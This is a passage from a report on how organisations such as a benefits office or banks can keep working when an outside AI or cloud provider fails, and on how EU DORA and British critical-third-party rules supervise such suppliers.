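If managers later cut the staff to 25, the remaining caseworkers could decide only 250 claims a day by hand, and 50 urgent claimants would join the queue each day. If there were still 40 caseworkers, but they were so out of practice that each decided only six claims a day, they would decide only 240. Either change would move the use from Tier 2 toward Tier 1, even though the model, the contract and the emergency plan stayed the same.

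Each caseworker could decide claims by hand one day a month to keep their skills. Each would handle 10 claims that day instead of 25, so the office would make 600 fewer decisions a month. One extra caseworker could make up most of that. If the office also tested a second provider on 500 old claims every month, the checking would take about 1,000 hours a year, or a little over half of one person's time.

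| Preparation | Claims decided per day without the main model | Standing cost | Works if all outside providers stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 caseworkers in practice | 400 | About one salary | Yes |
| Weaker model on the office's own computers | 600 | Two computers, upkeep and testing | Yes |
| Tested second provider | 1,000 | Over half a salary, plus fees | No |
| 60 extra caseworkers | 1,000 | 60 salaries | Yes |

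The option in the last row does cost too much, which is the usual objection to duplication. But for about two salaries plus fees, the office could have a second provider for most failures and a reduced manual service for the worst ones. A charity with three employees would find even that expensive, and might do better to accept a delay.

These measures help only if someone notices that the model has become worse. Shelby recommends deciding in advance how many errors would count as a failure, and regularly testing the model on cases with known answers. If the office kept 1,000 old claims and the model usually got 30 wrong, an update that got 50 wrong would stand out at once. A program could compare most of the answers with the known ones, so caseworkers would need to read only those that differed. But the old claims wouldn't reveal mistakes about a new kind of benefit, and the office would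 still need a substitute to switch to.

### Critical suppliers to finance

Financial regulators have begun to supervise some technology suppliers directly. In the European Union, they do so under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. On November 18, 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 critical providers. They started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed how much the financial system relied on each provider and how easily customers could replace it (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

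The 19 include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the software maker SAP, Bloomberg, and telephone companies such as Orange. According to PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*, the authorities can inspect these companies, make recommendations and demand plans to fix problems. If a provider persistently ignores a serious risk, national regulators can require financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with it. That threat is weakest against providers that nobody can replace, because cutting one off would cause the stoppage that the regulators want to prevent.

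On December 2, 2026, the list still had no company that specializes in AI. CNA reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expected AI companies to meet the criteria in the future but gave no date. An official at Ireland's central bank expected one to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

DORA already affects AI companies through their customers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that financial firms must include in their technology contracts plans for continuity, the return of data in a portable form, and rights to inspect the supplier and to leave. A bank that rents a model can therefore insist on some of the protections the benefits office would want, whether or not the model's maker is on the list.

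Britain has a separate system for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury chooses them, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them together. The first four, designated from July 13, 2026, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI company. The supervision covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, such as BlackRock's investment platform.

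Under the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), a designated supplier must map what each of these services depends on, manage the risks from its own suppliers, control changes to its systems, and plan for how a service would end. It must also test whether it could keep operating in severe but plausible conditions, and rehearse its response to incidents. It must give the regulators a self-assessment within three months and another every year, which its customers also receive. When something fails, the supplier must report it as soon as practicable, and the regulators expect a final report within 30 working days of the repair.

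The three months ended around October 13 for the first four suppliers. A week later, Google's London data center lost power. The new rules could hardly have prevented the outage so soon, but they may help regulators find out whether other suppliers' backup generators have the same weakness.

Supervising a provider can make failures rarer and restarts faster, but it doesn't give customers a substitute. In the earlier calculation, two providers were each down for 88 hours a year, with a tenth of that time due to a shared cause. If supervision halved one provider's downtime, a customer who used only that provider would still lose 44 hours a year. A customer who could switch to the second provider would lose fewer than ten, even without supervision.

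Many failures also have nothing to do with suppliers. According to the first annual report under DORA, outside companies caused a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Most of the rest presumably began inside financial firms, like the software bug at JPMorgan Chase in November.

### Does supervision favor large suppliers?

When the British regulators consulted on their rules, nine of the 62 respondents feared a "halo effect", in which banks would see the designated suppliers as safer and move their business to them. That would make the sector depend even more on the same few companies. Five respondents feared instead that designation would put suppliers at a disadvantage. The regulators forbade suppliers to present designation as a mark of approval. They also argued that the cost of compliance would offset any advantage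 from designation, though nine respondents expected suppliers to pass this cost on to customers.

The regulators thought designation was unlikely to seriously distort the market, but it is so recent that there is little evidence either way. Small AI companies may have more trouble with their customers' demands than with designation. Amazon can spread the cost of inspections and continuity plans over thousands of customers, but a company with 30 employees may lose a bank's business because it can't afford them. Banks would then have fewer substitute providers, although each would be better prepared.

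Regulators can look for the shared dependencies that Shelby says a single firm can't see. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle 'critical'* reports a Treasury finding that two-thirds of British firms rely on the same four clouds.

Even regulators see only part of the AI supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company that trains a model doesn't know how customers will use it, while the customers may not know its weaknesses. Suppliers keep some of this knowledge secret for commercial reasons. Other risks appear only when several companies' products work together, so nobody knows about them beforehand. The paper concludes that regulators should look further up the supply chain. Microsoft funded the research, but this conclusion isn't obviously in its interest.

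The EU's list names European subsidiaries of the American companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives European regulators. The regulators could ask an American company how it would handle an order like the one that withdrew Fable 5, but they couldn't cancel the order.

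In January 2026 Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers under the new system. After the government chose only cloud companies in July, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said there may come a time to consider AI firms too, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. The Treasury wants to keep the number of designations small. Supervising cloud providers would help if a data center failed, but it might do nothing about a faulty update from a separate company whose model runs there.

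### Logistics and government

Logistics seems to have no equivalent of these lists. The EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires many transport companies and public bodies to plan for continuity and manage the risks from their suppliers, and it sets security duties for cloud providers. Shelby mentions a British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with wider duties to report incidents and manage supply chains. These measures could make a port or a trucking firm better prepared, but that is different from supervising a supplier because a whole industry would stop without it. When Blue Yonder failed, no regulator was responsible for checking whether its 3,000 customers could all cope without it at the same time.

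The British government keeps a list of its most important suppliers. TechUK's *Only one of the government's 12 key tech suppliers is UK-based* (2026) counts 36 of these "Strategic Suppliers", which public bodies paid more than £25 billion in the last financial year. Twelve are technology companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle, and none specializes in AI. Officials called Crown Representatives deal with the suppliers for the government. This gives the government a way to negotiate, but it is not a program for testing whether public services could continue without those suppliers.

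A British benefits office could rent its AI model through the same Microsoft cloud as a bank. Financial regulators would examine Microsoft's services to the bank, and the office might benefit if this led Microsoft to improve its backup power. But those regulators would have no reason to check whether 300 people without money for food could still get a decision that day if the service failed.
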